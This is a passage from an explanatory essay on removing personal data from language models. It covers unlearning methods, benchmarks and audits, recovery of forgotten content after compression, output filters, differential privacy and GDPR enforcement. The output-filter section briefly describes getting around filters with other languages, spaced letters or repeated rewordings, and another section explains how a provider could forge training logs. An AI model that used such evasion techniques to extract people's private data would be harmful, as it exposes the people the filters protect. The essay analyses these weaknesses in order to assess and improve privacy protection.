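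## Unlearning without a guarantee and filters on outputs

A company that has trained a language model in the usual way can't split its data into shards afterwards, and it may not want to spend millions of dollars on a new training run. It can still adjust the existing parameters until the model stops producing Maria's data, which researchers call approximate unlearning. For large language models, there is no proof that the data's influence is gone, so the company has to rely on tests. The company can also leave the parameters unchanged and block certain answers.

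### How the methods change a model

Most methods use two sets of examples. The forget set contains the records to be removed, and the retain set is a sample of the rest, which helps preserve the model's other abilities.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the training rule for the forget set:

new value = old value + η × slope

Each step now increases the error on those records. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the hospital's formula predicts five days for Maria instead of nine. One step on her row changes a to 0.99996 and b to 0.0984, which lowers her prediction by 0.06 days. But the prediction for an 80-year-old uses the same two parameters and falls twice as much, by 0.13 days.

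Gradient ascent does similar damage to language models, because Maria's post consists mostly of ordinary words that the model also uses in other text. The method also has no natural stopping point. A model that was never trained on her post would still give it some probability, but gradient ascent keeps pushing the probability towards zero, and after enough steps the model produces gibberish. Developers therefore stop early or alternate the steps with ordinary training on the retain set.

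Preference-based methods treat the post as a bad answer. The best known, negative preference optimisation, compares the post's probability in the adjusted model, p, with its probability in the original model, p₀, and multiplies each step of gradient ascent by

weight = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

The developer chooses β. With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, so the method slows down before it ruins the model. The method needs the original model's probabilities as well as the forget set. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) describes related methods that create negative examples to teach a model to avoid certain answers. The company could train its chatbot to reply that it doesn't know where Maria lives, but the chatbot might then also refuse to give the address of a politician's office.

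A developer can also edit only some of the parameters. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes an early method that records how each training example changed the parameters and later subtracts those changes. This method needs a lot of storage and ignores how those changes affected all later updates. Hessian-based methods apply the Newton step from certified removal to neural networks, where its proof does not hold. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) proposes finding the small part of a network that produces a particular fact and changing only that part. Any such edit can damage other facts that depend on the same parameters.

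The last group of methods changes a model's internal representations. A neural network processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. RMU trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, texts from the forget set produce a fixed random list, while texts from the retain set produce nearly the same lists as before. When someone asks about the removed subject, the later layers receive noise and the answer becomes incoherent. Researchers developed RMU to block dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, which is a broad topic covered by many texts. It seems less suited to removing one person's address, because questions about Maria look much like questions about anyone else.

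Models tend to get worse as developers remove more data. Grasshoff and colleagues report that performance can fall exponentially, an effect known as catastrophic unlearning, and that some groups of people may suffer more than others. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which gives their operators another reason to avoid unlearning. Whether a controller can refuse an erasure request because unlearning would ruin its model is still unclear.

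### Benchmarks and audits

Two test datasets from 2024 became the usual benchmarks. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on all of them and another on all but 20, then try to make the first behave like the second. None of the methods in the original tests did this effectively.

The MUSE benchmark tests unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether a model still copies the text, can answer questions about it or reveals that it was in the training data, and whether the model keeps its other abilities. Most of the eight unlearning methods first tested reduced copying, but only one avoided serious leaks about what had been in the training data.

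A method can stop the model from copying Maria's post and still leak information about it. If the company pushes the post's probability far below that of similar posts, the low value shows that someone removed it. The best result is therefore the probability that a model trained without the post would give it, which is rarely zero. Both benchmarks are also easier than Maria's case because researchers know exactly which texts to remove, whereas the company may have missed quotations of her post and the neighbour's description of her house.

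Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, used a stricter test on small models. They picked 4,500 images from a standard collection and trained a network on a random half of them plus the rest of the collection. They then applied an unlearning method to that half and used a version of the LiRA attack to guess which of the 4,500 images had been in it. Accurate guesses rule out low values of ε, the limit on how far the unlearned model can differ from a retrained one.

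One method was to continue training on the retain set. Afterwards, the network classified 93% of the retained images correctly but only 59% of the forgotten ones, close to its 53% on new images. The guesses showed that ε was at least 81.5, even though these accuracies suggest successful forgetting. The lower bound for gradient ascent was 79.5. The Hessian-based method did worst, with a bound of 142.5, and also damaged the network most. The network's accuracy on retained images was 69%, hardly better than the 67% on the images it was supposed to forget.

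These bounds apply to removing 2,250 images at once. Spread evenly, a bound of 81.5 would be about 0.04 per image. The audit therefore shows that the methods failed to remove the batch, but not that any particular image was badly exposed. Results also varied between models. In a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays, the bound was only 0.17 for gradient ascent, compared with 16.06 for continued training.

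Two recent methods that have a guarantee for neural networks passed the audit with bounds near zero. However, the auditors tested them with only six large groups of images, which allow 20 combinations. One method passed even when its developers' formula guaranteed only ε = 100,000, which is too weak to protect anyone. Passing this audit is therefore much weaker evidence than failing it.

### Forgotten content that comes back

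Developers often compress a finished model by quantisation so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits. With four bits, the program rounds each parameter to the nearest of 16 values.

Compressing a model by rounding its parameters can undo unlearning. *Forgetting That Sticks* reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, even a large unlearning step changes each parameter by about 0.000001, while the rounded values are about 0.00084 apart. If the parameters are spread evenly between these values, only about one in 840 will round differently after the change, so the compressed model will be almost the same as it would have been without unlearning.

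According to *Forgetting That Sticks*, researchers reported in 2025 that up to 83% of the forgotten content came back after models were compressed to four bits. *QUAIL* (2026) found recovery above 80% in some settings. These are the worst cases. In the tests in *Forgetting That Sticks*, content came back with every gradient-based method, but recovery scores rose by only 0.06 to 0.07.

*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, using TOFU, MUSE's news articles and a set of biographies. Compressing the model to eight bits did no harm, but compressing it to four bits brought forgotten content back, especially on the harder datasets. No method combined strong forgetting, good general performance and resistance to compression. When the researchers tuned a method until its forgetting survived compression, accuracy on the retained data collapsed.

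Some newer methods do better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports scores on MUSE after compression to four bits, where lower scores mean that less of the forgotten text remains:

| Test | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| Copying news articles | 1.10 | 5.79 |
| Answering questions about the news | 19.37 | 28.80 |
| Copying the books | 0.90 | 0.87 |
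| Answering questions about the books | 30.90 | 25.48 |

The model hardly copied the texts even after compression, but its answers to questions about the news improved noticeably. For a person's address, these answers matter more than exact copying.

Rounding away small changes may not be the only reason compression undoes forgetting. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) finds that forgetting can depend on parameter settings so precise that slight noise is enough to disturb it. If so, making larger changes will not always help. The paper's method searches for settings that are less sensitive to small disturbances. On MUSE, forgetting survived compression much better with this method, and general performance was comparable.

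Further training can also restore what a model seemed to have lost. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) let an attacker fine-tune a model on some of the removed facts. The model then recovered 88% of its original accuracy on other removed facts that could not be guessed from the first ones. Most of the information had evidently stayed in the parameters.

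A company that runs its own model can at least test the compressed version it offers to users. If it publishes the model, anyone can compress it or train it further. Maria's former partner could compress it without the original training data or any particular skill.

### Why parameters cannot prove removal

Maria may want evidence that the company has done what it says. Thudi and colleagues show that neither the model's parameters nor a training log can provide that evidence.

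Models are usually trained on small batches of records, and each step uses the average slope of the records in the batch. Suppose the hospital trains a model with one parameter to estimate the average stay, and the parameter is currently 5. Each patient's slope is 5 minus the number of days they stayed. If a batch contains Maria, who stayed nine days, and a patient who stayed three, the slopes are −4 and 2, which average −1. If it instead contains two patients who stayed five and seven days, the slopes are 0 and −2, which also average −1, so both batches change the parameter in the same way.

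The hospital could therefore keep its model, replace Maria's batch in the log with the other one and claim it never used her record. An auditor who repeated every step would find no error. In a large network the match is only approximate, but auditors have to tolerate small differences because computers round numbers differently. Thudi and colleagues forged logs this way for standard models and datasets.

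They conclude that a developer can only claim to have used a particular unlearning procedure, and that outsiders must be able to check that it ran. One possibility is verifiable computation, which produces a mathematical proof that a computer carried out a given program. The developer would have to set this up beforehand and would still have to show that the program's input data was complete.

Thudi and colleagues go further and say that comparing parameters is the wrong way to define unlearning, since a developer could satisfy the definition without changing the model. Their argument is convincing against a definition that requires only that someone could have reached the same parameters without Maria's record. It is less damaging to definitions based on probability, because a forger picks a convenient batch that random selection would rarely have produced. Forging a log also doesn't change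 the model's behavior, so if the model gave out Maria's address before, it still will, and testing its answers can show this.

Such a test can show that unlearning failed, but it cannot prove that it worked. People can also plant a distinctive pattern in their own data and check whether the model still reacts to it after unlearning, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest provider can get around this check. Grasshoff and colleagues found no standard way to verify unlearning. For now, an authority would have to examine both the unlearning procedure and the model's answers.

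### How removal can expose the removed person

Unlearning can reveal the data it was meant to protect. The gradient ascent step on Maria's row lowered a by 0.00004 and b by 0.0016. In this formula, the slope for b is the slope for a multiplied by the patient's age. Anyone with both the old and new formulas can therefore divide the change in b by the change in a to get her age, 40. If they also know that η is 0.00001, they can work out that the old formula underestimated her stay by four days. Adding this to its prediction of five days gives her exact stay, nine days.

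Most models are much more complicated, and an update usually covers many records, so an attacker will seldom get such a clear result. But the principle also applies to language models. If the company trains its model to forget Maria's address, her former partner can compare the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to each of the 20 towns on his list. The right town is probably the one whose probability dropped most, even if it did not stand out in the old version.

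Removing many people's data in one update makes it harder to tell whose data caused which change. It also helps if the developer stops unlearning before the probability falls below that of a retrained model. Neither measure gives a guarantee, and a company can't take back old versions that people have downloaded. Maria may be safer if the company makes no targeted change to the published model and instead leaves her post out when it trains the next one from scratch, because the two models will also differ in many other ways.

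### Removing influence and suppressing output

Unlearning originally meant removing the influence of certain training data. Developers of language models now also use the word for making certain answers less likely. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that achieving one of these aims does not achieve the other.

A model can keep information that it no longer shows to users, as the compression results demonstrate. It can also produce information that its developer has removed from the training data. For example, it may generate a particular phone number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also describe an image generator that was trained only on freely licensed pictures but could still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because people had taken photographs of the character, probably at places such as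 Disney World.

The same can happen with sensitive facts. Suppose the company retrains its model without anything about Maria, and a user then tells the chatbot Maria's age, job and symptoms. The model may infer her illness from what it learned about other patients. Deleting her own records can't prevent this. Removing everything about similar people would be absurd, and would also discard data they may have been happy to provide.

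The aim that matters depends on the reason for the request. If Maria has withdrawn her consent, blocking answers does not resolve her complaint, because the company is still using a model shaped by her data. If she is afraid that her former partner will find her, she needs the chatbot to stop giving her address, whatever its source.

Bogen and colleagues classify most unlearning methods for language models as suppression, because nobody can guarantee that the data's influence is gone. That classification seems right for the methods in this section. A company that uses gradient ascent on Maria's post should tell her that it has made her data harder to extract, not that it has erased the data.

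### How output filters work

An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer before the user sees it. The simplest filters look for fixed text, such as Maria's full name together with her street. Others use a classifier, a second model that estimates whether an answer discloses private information. A provider can also block certain questions before they reach the model, or give the model hidden instructions about what to avoid, though these are unreliable.

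A filter that blocks exact text is precise but easy to get around. A user can ask for a blocked address in another language or with spaces between the letters. A classifier catches more rewordings but also blocks more harmless answers. If one reworded question in 100 gets past the filter, someone who tries 100 independent rewordings has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once.

The filter also needs to recognise what it should block, so the company has to keep some of the data Maria wanted deleted. Storing only a hash of her phone number would offer little protection, since anyone who obtains the hash can hash all possible numbers until one matches. Users may also notice that the chatbot is hiding something, for instance if it answers questions about everyone in Maria's street except her.

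An output filter does not change the model's parameters, so employees who use the model without the filter can still get the personal data, and so can anyone who steals the model. A filter offers hardly any protection for a published model, since users run the model themselves and can leave the filter out.

### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has brought two complaints that raise the question of whether blocking is enough. In the first, from April 2024, ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a public figure, whom Fortune (2024) identified as noyb's founder, Max Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was not technically possible. It said it could block data in answers to certain prompts, such as those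 with his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which first tried to bring about a settlement. As noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records, the authority decided in September 2024 that the case was not Austria's alone, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still showed the complaint as pending in October 2026.

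The second complaint concerns a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the number and sex of his children and his home town were correct. He contacted OpenAI and, according to noyb's complaint (2025), received only a standard reply. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the statement and fine-tune its model so that it produces accurate results about him. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data and suggested a fine.

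By then, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about people, and it no longer repeated the story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) argues that the false data may still be in the model and that the man can be sure it is gone only if OpenAI retrains the whole model. The DPC has since taken over as lead authority, and noyb still listed the case as pending in late November 2026.

Retraining may not be the right remedy, because a new model could invent a similar story. Fine-tuning, which noyb asked for in its complaint, could make the story less likely, but nobody could guarantee the result. The authorities also have to decide whether an invented story is personal data. In his analysis *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Jansen says this depends on whether the statement appears fictional or factual. ChatGPT presented the murders as fact, with real details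 about the man's family.

OpenAI's response to another complaint shows what a person can currently expect. A Dutch user had asked for a copy of their personal data in its training sets and later objected to the use of their data for training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI said it has no index by person. It can search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about someone. It found no instance of the user's address and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs, but this promise did not cover models it had already trained. The DPC treated the complaint as settled after the user did not reply to its last letter.

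OpenAI also has a form for requesting the removal of personal data from ChatGPT's answers. In *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, The Decoder expected the form to limit the damage without solving the underlying problem.

### Whether a filter is a proportionate remedy

Filters are faster and cheaper than retraining. A company can block an address within hours, while a new training run takes weeks and the new model might still reveal the address. A filter doesn't make the model worse at other tasks, and the company can correct the filter if it blocks too much. Filters are also one of the few measures that work against false statements with no source in the training data.

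EU law already accepts suppression when search companies delist pages. Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 ruling in which the CJEU required Google to delist results in the EU but not worldwide. Google had to prevent users in the EU from reaching the links through a search for the name, or at least "seriously discourage" them. A court could set a similar standard for chatbots and ask how hard it is to extract the information after the company has done its best to suppress it. Bogen and colleagues expect that courts would judge suppression by whether the company's effort was reasonable or proportionate.

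noyb objects that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as much as to data it shows to others. On this view, a company that hides a false or unlawfully used address is still processing it. The comparison with delisting also has limits, because the public has no interest in keeping a private person's address in a language model where nobody is supposed to see it.

Filters could weaken the incentive to build models that allow real erasure. If blocking outputs always counts as compliance, a developer has little reason to record its sources or plan for retraining. Grasshoff and colleagues see filters mainly as emergency measures for when any other measure would be disproportionate, and cite the CNIL's guidance.

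The objections are strongest if the company had no right to use the data and tests show that the model has retained it. In that case, a filter should be temporary, and the company should set a date by which it will replace the model with one trained without the data. If the model merely invents statements about someone, there may be nothing specific to remove, and a good filter may be the best permanent remedy.

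The company should filter Maria's address out of the model's answers at once, whatever it decides about the model itself. It should test the filter with reworded questions and other languages, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. It must also make sure the filter doesn't block every answer about other people with her name.

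## Measures taken before training

Once a company has found Maria's post, it can delete the post from a training dataset in minutes. After training, removing it may require a new training run that costs millions of dollars. In its July 2026 draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB says that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training, and it counts this against developers when weighing their legitimate interest against people's rights. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October, according to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean*, so the final version may differ.

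### What the EDPB wants developers to do

Before collecting data, developers should define precisely what they need. They should leave out websites that mainly serve minors, typically contain certain sensitive details or use technical barriers against scraping. During collection, they should filter out details with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers. The EDPB also suggests removing duplicates, offering opt-outs and replacing names with placeholders.

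Measures taken before training can decide whether the training is lawful. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company collects voice recordings to build a voice generator but takes no additional measures to protect them, so it cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, the developer of a text model uses only freely accessible content that people have clearly made public themselves, limits memorisation and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights, among other things. This developer will generally meet the test for legitimate interest.

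Privacy World, a blog of the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects that the EDPB's demands are inconsistent with its own admission. Output filters count in the developer's favour, although they only stop the model from showing the data and do not remove it. The blog also notes that developers who crawl without narrow criteria cannot know in advance what they will collect, yet must set precise criteria and filters beforehand. In its view, compliance therefore amounts to keeping a good record of one's efforts.

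The objection to output filters is slightly overstated, because Maria is safer if strangers can't get her address out of a chatbot. But it is a good reason to give more credit to measures that keep data out of the model. Developers can also learn more in advance than the blog suggests. Hong and colleagues estimated the number of résumés in CommonPool from a sample of one image in a thousand, and a developer could examine a small trial crawl in the same way. This would show what kinds of personal data to expect and which websites contain them, but not whose data they are.

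### Collecting less and filtering the rest

If the company never collects the forum, it has none of Maria's data from there to find, delete or unlearn. Excluding whole websites is therefore the most reliable measure, but it depends on decisions Maria doesn't make. The forum's operator chooses whether to block crawlers, and another website may have copied her post. The EDPB also suggests excluding public directories of people's addresses, since people may not realise they are listed.

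Filters typically search the remaining text for patterns, such as a plus sign followed by 10 to 13 digits, and delete each match or replace it with a placeholder. Such a filter will find most phone numbers, but also some order numbers. It will miss an email address spelt out as "maria at example dot com" and a description such as "the woman at number 12". Even a filter that catches 99% of ten million phone numbers leaves 100,000 in the dataset.

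Names are harder to detect because they have no fixed format, so developers need a second model to recognise them. Replacing every name with a placeholder would break the link between Maria and her post, unless the rest of the text identifies her. It would also prevent the model being trained from learning who the prime minister is. A developer of a general chatbot will probably not accept that, but a hospital that trains a model to summarise medical letters does not need patients' names.

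### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicate texts lowers the risk of memorisation, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text, although the EDPB gives no figures for this measure. Deduplication still leaves one copy of each text, and it misses posts in which neighbours mention Maria's address in their own words.

Developers also repeat texts on purpose so that the model learns more from their best sources. The training data for Google's VaultGemma model, for example, could include the same document up to seven times.

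The company should also apply opt-outs before it removes duplicates. Otherwise the one copy it keeps may come from a website that Maria didn't know to name.

### Opt-out lists and time to use them

People who exercise the right to object must normally give reasons relating to their situation. The EDPB and the CNIL suggest that developers let people opt out without giving reasons, even before any data is collected. People would tell the developer how to recognise them on particular websites, for instance by their username on a forum.

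A developer that offers an opt-out before training has to keep a list of the people who have used it, with enough detail to recognise them. Article 11 of the GDPR does not require the developer to keep such details, but according to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, a developer that offers an opt-out as an extra safeguard may process the data it needs for this purpose. The list is still a security risk, because anyone who steals it learns which accounts belong to each person and that the person wanted them left out.

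The developer can reduce this risk by storing only hashes, computed with a secret key so that a thief cannot recover usernames by hashing guesses and comparing the results. This works for a username or a web address, but a hash of Maria's name misses every misspelling. A list of names would also exclude everyone else with those names. This may not matter much for a training dataset, since the developer loses a few thousand pages out of billions, but a politician who shares Maria's name might disappear from the model too.

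Each developer also keeps its own list, so Maria would have to register with companies she has never heard of. A shared list would let her register once, but it would be a more attractive target for thieves.

The CNIL advises developers to wait for a "reasonable period" between assembling a dataset and training on it, so that people have time to exercise their rights. It doesn't say how long, but two weeks would be too short, because the GDPR's deadlines for answering requests would let the developer begin training with many still unanswered.

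A waiting period achieves little if nobody knows about the dataset. The EDPB would let a company that scrapes old posts by thousands or millions of people publish a notice on its own website instead of contacting everyone. Privacy World describes such notices as "read by no one" in practice. But the EDPB expects a developer that collects recent discussions among 5,000 people, and has their email addresses, to notify each of them. The hospital can also write to its 10,000 patients, so a waiting period would be much more useful to them than to people whose posts are in a web crawl.

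### Objecting to Meta's training

Meta had contact details for its users, so it could tell them directly how to opt out of training through an objection form. When it first planned to train on European users' public posts in 2024, Meta said it had sent more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to the form, according to Data Phoenix's *Meta expressed its disappointment at having to pause training*. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reports in its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) that Meta then made the form easier to use, made sure it worked inside its apps and gave users more notice before training began in May 2025.

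*Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, describes Meta's objection form and its limits. Users do not have to give reasons, and Meta confirms each objection. But an objection covers only future training, and a user who appears in a photo posted by a friend has to ask the friend to object or delete the photo. Users also cannot object to training on their conversations with Meta's chatbot. People without an account can use another form, which requires more details and supporting documents.

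The commissioner also warned that training data becomes part of a model and that nobody can remove its influence. A year earlier, the same authority had argued that language models contain no personal data. The two statements are compatible because a post can influence a model without being recoverable from it, but users who read the warning may be surprised that they have no rights over the model.

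Surveys suggest that many users did not notice Meta's messages. As an opponent of Meta's plans, noyb commissioned a survey of 1,000 people in Germany who use Facebook or Instagram at least monthly. The results, from June 2025, are in noyb's *Meta KI-Training* (2025):

| Answer | Share of those asked |
|---|---|
| Had heard that Meta was using people's data for AI training | 73% |
| Remembered the notification (Instagram users) | 40% |
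| Remembered the email (Facebook users) | 39% |
| Wanted Meta to use their data | 7% |
| Did not want Meta to use their data | 66% |
| Did not care | 27% |

noyb (2025) concludes that Meta should have asked for consent. Some people may have read the message and forgotten it, but the results still show how much depends on the default. Meta can use the public posts of everyone who misses the message, including people who would have refused. The survey did not ask who had actually objected, and the Irish statement gives no number either, so it is unclear how many of the 66% used the form.

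Meta's objection form was still available in October 2026. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) describes users who had recently received Meta's approval by email. LinkedIn offers an opt-out in its account settings. According to *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2025), LinkedIn also narrowed the data it would use and excluded users under 18 after talks with the Irish data protection authority.

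Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) negotiates many such changes before companies launch their products. In September 2026 it reported on its work with about 180 AI products and services over five years (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It made recommendations in most cases, and it names legitimate interest and transparency as critical areas. Both affect the right to object, which applies when a company relies on legitimate interest and which people can use only if they know about the training.

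An opt-out is unsuitable for some uses of data. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that users' AI agents could read. Someone who writes to a friend with such an agent connected to their inbox has no reason to suspect that there is anything to object to. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that the companies had agreed not to train on such messages (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). The DPC considers training on private communications a breach of the GDPR.

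### Training with differential privacy

Developers can also limit what a model learns from any one record that stays in the dataset. The usual method is DP-SGD, which builds differential privacy, the mathematical limit on one person's influence, into each step of gradient descent. The program calculates the slopes for each example separately and shrinks them if they are too large:

clipped slopes = slopes × min(1, C / length)

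The length is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, and C is a limit that the developer chooses. The program then adds up the clipped slopes of all the examples in the batch, adds random noise and changes the parameters:

new value = old value − η × (sum of clipped slopes + noise) / batch size

The noise is different for each parameter, with a typical size of σ × C.

With the hospital's formula for length of stay, Maria's slopes are −4 for a and −160 for b, so their length is about 160. If C is 1, they shrink to −0.025 and −0.9997. Her record can't add more than a length of 1 to the total, however unusual her stay was. If σ is also 1, the noise is typically as large as her whole contribution. But if the records of 1,000 patients in the batch all push a parameter in the same direction, their total can be close to 1,000, and the noise is small by comparison. The model therefore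 learns patterns that many records share, and very little that is specific to one record.

Each training step uses up some of the privacy limit, and the program tracks the total ε. The total grows more slowly if the batches are chosen at random, because an observer doesn't know which steps used a given person's record. Developers usually choose ε and the number of steps first, then calculate how much noise they need.

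### VaultGemma

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, with ε of at most 2 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). At its release, it was the largest language model with published parameters trained entirely with differential privacy. Its batches averaged about 518,000 pieces of text, which kept the noise small compared with the total.

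The researchers prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50 exactly or almost exactly, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they compared had memorised some text. A more targeted attack might still extract training text.

This protection made the model much less capable:

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
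|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues compare the usefulness of VaultGemma, Google's differentially private language model, to that of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may be due to Gemma 3's newer training methods. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement of the model that the noise added for privacy also makes training less stable.

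In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopaedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, VaultGemma, which is differentially private, got an average of 39.5% of its claims right, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. Gemma 2, which is twice VaultGemma's size but was trained on the same mix of data, reached 50.3%. GPT-2 scored about the same as VaultGemma, at 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

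The researchers also trained a small GPT-2 model on invented facts in 15 passes through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even with 60 repetitions.

This partly helps Maria, because a model that can't learn rare facts is unlikely to learn her address. But the models in the study often made up an answer instead of leaving the fact out. If the same happens with questions about people, differential privacy could lead to fewer complaints about disclosed addresses but more about invented ones.

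### One text is not one person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly two pages of text. If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular sequence was in the training data, access to the model can raise that estimate to at most 88%. A long document may fill several sequences, and if the same sequence occurs more than once, the guarantee applies to each copy separately.

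If Maria's address appears in five sequences, the limit for all five together is ε = 10, and the highest possible belief is 99.995%. A single post could put her address in five sequences if Google's program drew it five times, and posts by her neighbours would add more. These are worst cases, and the memorisation test suggests that the real risk is much lower, but the formula no longer gives her a useful guarantee.

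To give each person a guarantee, as the hospital can, the company would first have to work out who every text in its crawl is about, which would itself be a serious intrusion into people's privacy.

Adding differential privacy only at the end does not solve the problem either. Sinha and colleagues warn that a model may already have memorised personal details before a developer adapts it with DP-SGD.

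### Keeping personal data in a separate database

A developer can also keep personal records out of training and supply them to the model only when a question requires them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose the hospital wants an assistant that answers doctors' questions about patients. The hospital stores the patients' letters in a database. When a doctor asks about Maria, a search program finds her letters and adds them to the question, and the model writes an answer from them.

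If a hospital's AI assistant retrieves patients' letters from a database, the hospital can erase a patient's letters by deleting them from the database and the search index, without retraining the model. The assistant will then answer as if the letters had never been there, provided that no other document mentions the patient and the model was not trained on the patient's data. The hospital can check the result by asking the assistant about the patient. It can also correct a wrong diagnosis by editing one letter, and restrict each patient's letters to the doctors who treat that patient.

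The model still has to learn language from other texts, which usually come from the web. If its training data included Maria's forum post, deleting her hospital letters does not change what the model learned from the post. The design also cannot replace training when the aim is to find patterns across many patients. A program that predicts readmissions has to learn from their records, or at least from synthetic data or statistics made from them.

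The assistant also creates new copies of Maria's data. Its logs may contain her letters and each question about her, and doctors may have saved the answers. If the hospital later trains the model on these logs, it puts her data into the parameters, where it is harder to delete than in the database. The hospital therefore has to delete her data from the logs too, or keep the logs out of training.

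Differential privacy is difficult to combine with such a database. An answer about one patient should depend on that patient's record, so noise that hides the record would make the answer useless. Noise works better for questions about groups, but each answer reveals a little more, and Ramesh and colleagues note that a privacy guarantee remains hard to maintain over many questions.

Many chatbots search the whole web for information. The company running a chatbot can block a page from its search results, but it can't delete the page from someone else's website. The EDPB warns that a model connected to a web search tool could also help identify people who meant to write anonymously. Even if the company had never trained on Maria's post, her former partner could ask the chatbot to find it and combine it with the neighbour's description of her house.

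## What authorities can order and how the law may change

If the company refuses Maria's request or never answers it, she can sue the company or file a free complaint with a supervisory authority. A complaint may achieve more than a lawsuit about her own data, because the authority can examine how the company obtained its whole training dataset.

### The powers in Article 58(2)

Under Article 58(2) of the GDPR, an authority can warn or reprimand a company, order it to grant a person's request, or set a deadline for it to comply with the law. It can restrict or ban the processing of data, temporarily or permanently, and order the company to erase data and notify everyone who received them. It can also impose a fine, alone or together with an order. The maximum fine for violating people's rights, breaching the GDPR's basic principles, or disobeying an order is €20 million or 4% of worldwide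 annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An authority can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it. The CJEU confirmed this in March 2024, in a case about a Budapest district that had collected residents' data to distribute pandemic aid. Six months later, the court held that an authority does not have to use a corrective power if none is necessary to remedy the violation. The authority could therefore agree with Maria and still order nothing. She can take the authority to court if it rejects her complaint or tells her nothing about it for three months.

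Article 58(2) doesn't mention models, but the EDPB addressed them in Opinion 28/2024. If a developer trained a model on personal data without a valid legal basis, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing or order it to delete the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If deleting only that part is impossible, the authority can order the developer to delete the whole dataset, the model or both.

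Any such order must be proportionate. Authorities can consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They can also consider how the developer could correct the violation, and the EDPB gives retraining as an example. A developer that offers to retrain its model without the unlawful data therefore has a good argument against an order to delete the model. An authority could presumably also order retraining, since it can require a company to bring its processing into compliance.

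### The EDPB's three scenarios

The EDPB then considers whether someone may use a model that its developer trained unlawfully. In the first scenario, the model still contains personal data and the developer runs it. If an authority orders the developer to delete someone's data, the developer can't keep using those data in the model. Without such an order, the authority has to examine whether training the model and running it serve separate purposes, and how far the original violation affects the later use. A developer that relies on legitimate interest to run its chatbot has a weaker case if it trained the chatbot unlawfully, partly because people could not have expected their data to be used to train or run it.

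In the second scenario, another company runs the model, such as a shop that uses the language model trained on Maria's post to answer its customers. The shop is responsible for its own use, so it should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a violation. The check must be more thorough if the shop's use poses greater risks to the people in the training data. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but the EDPB doesn't treat this declaration as proof. If the developer built in filters that the shop cannot remove, these count in the shop's favour.

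This check relies partly on official findings, which are rare. A shop that searches for rulings against its supplier will usually find none, even if the supplier had no legal basis for a large part of its data.

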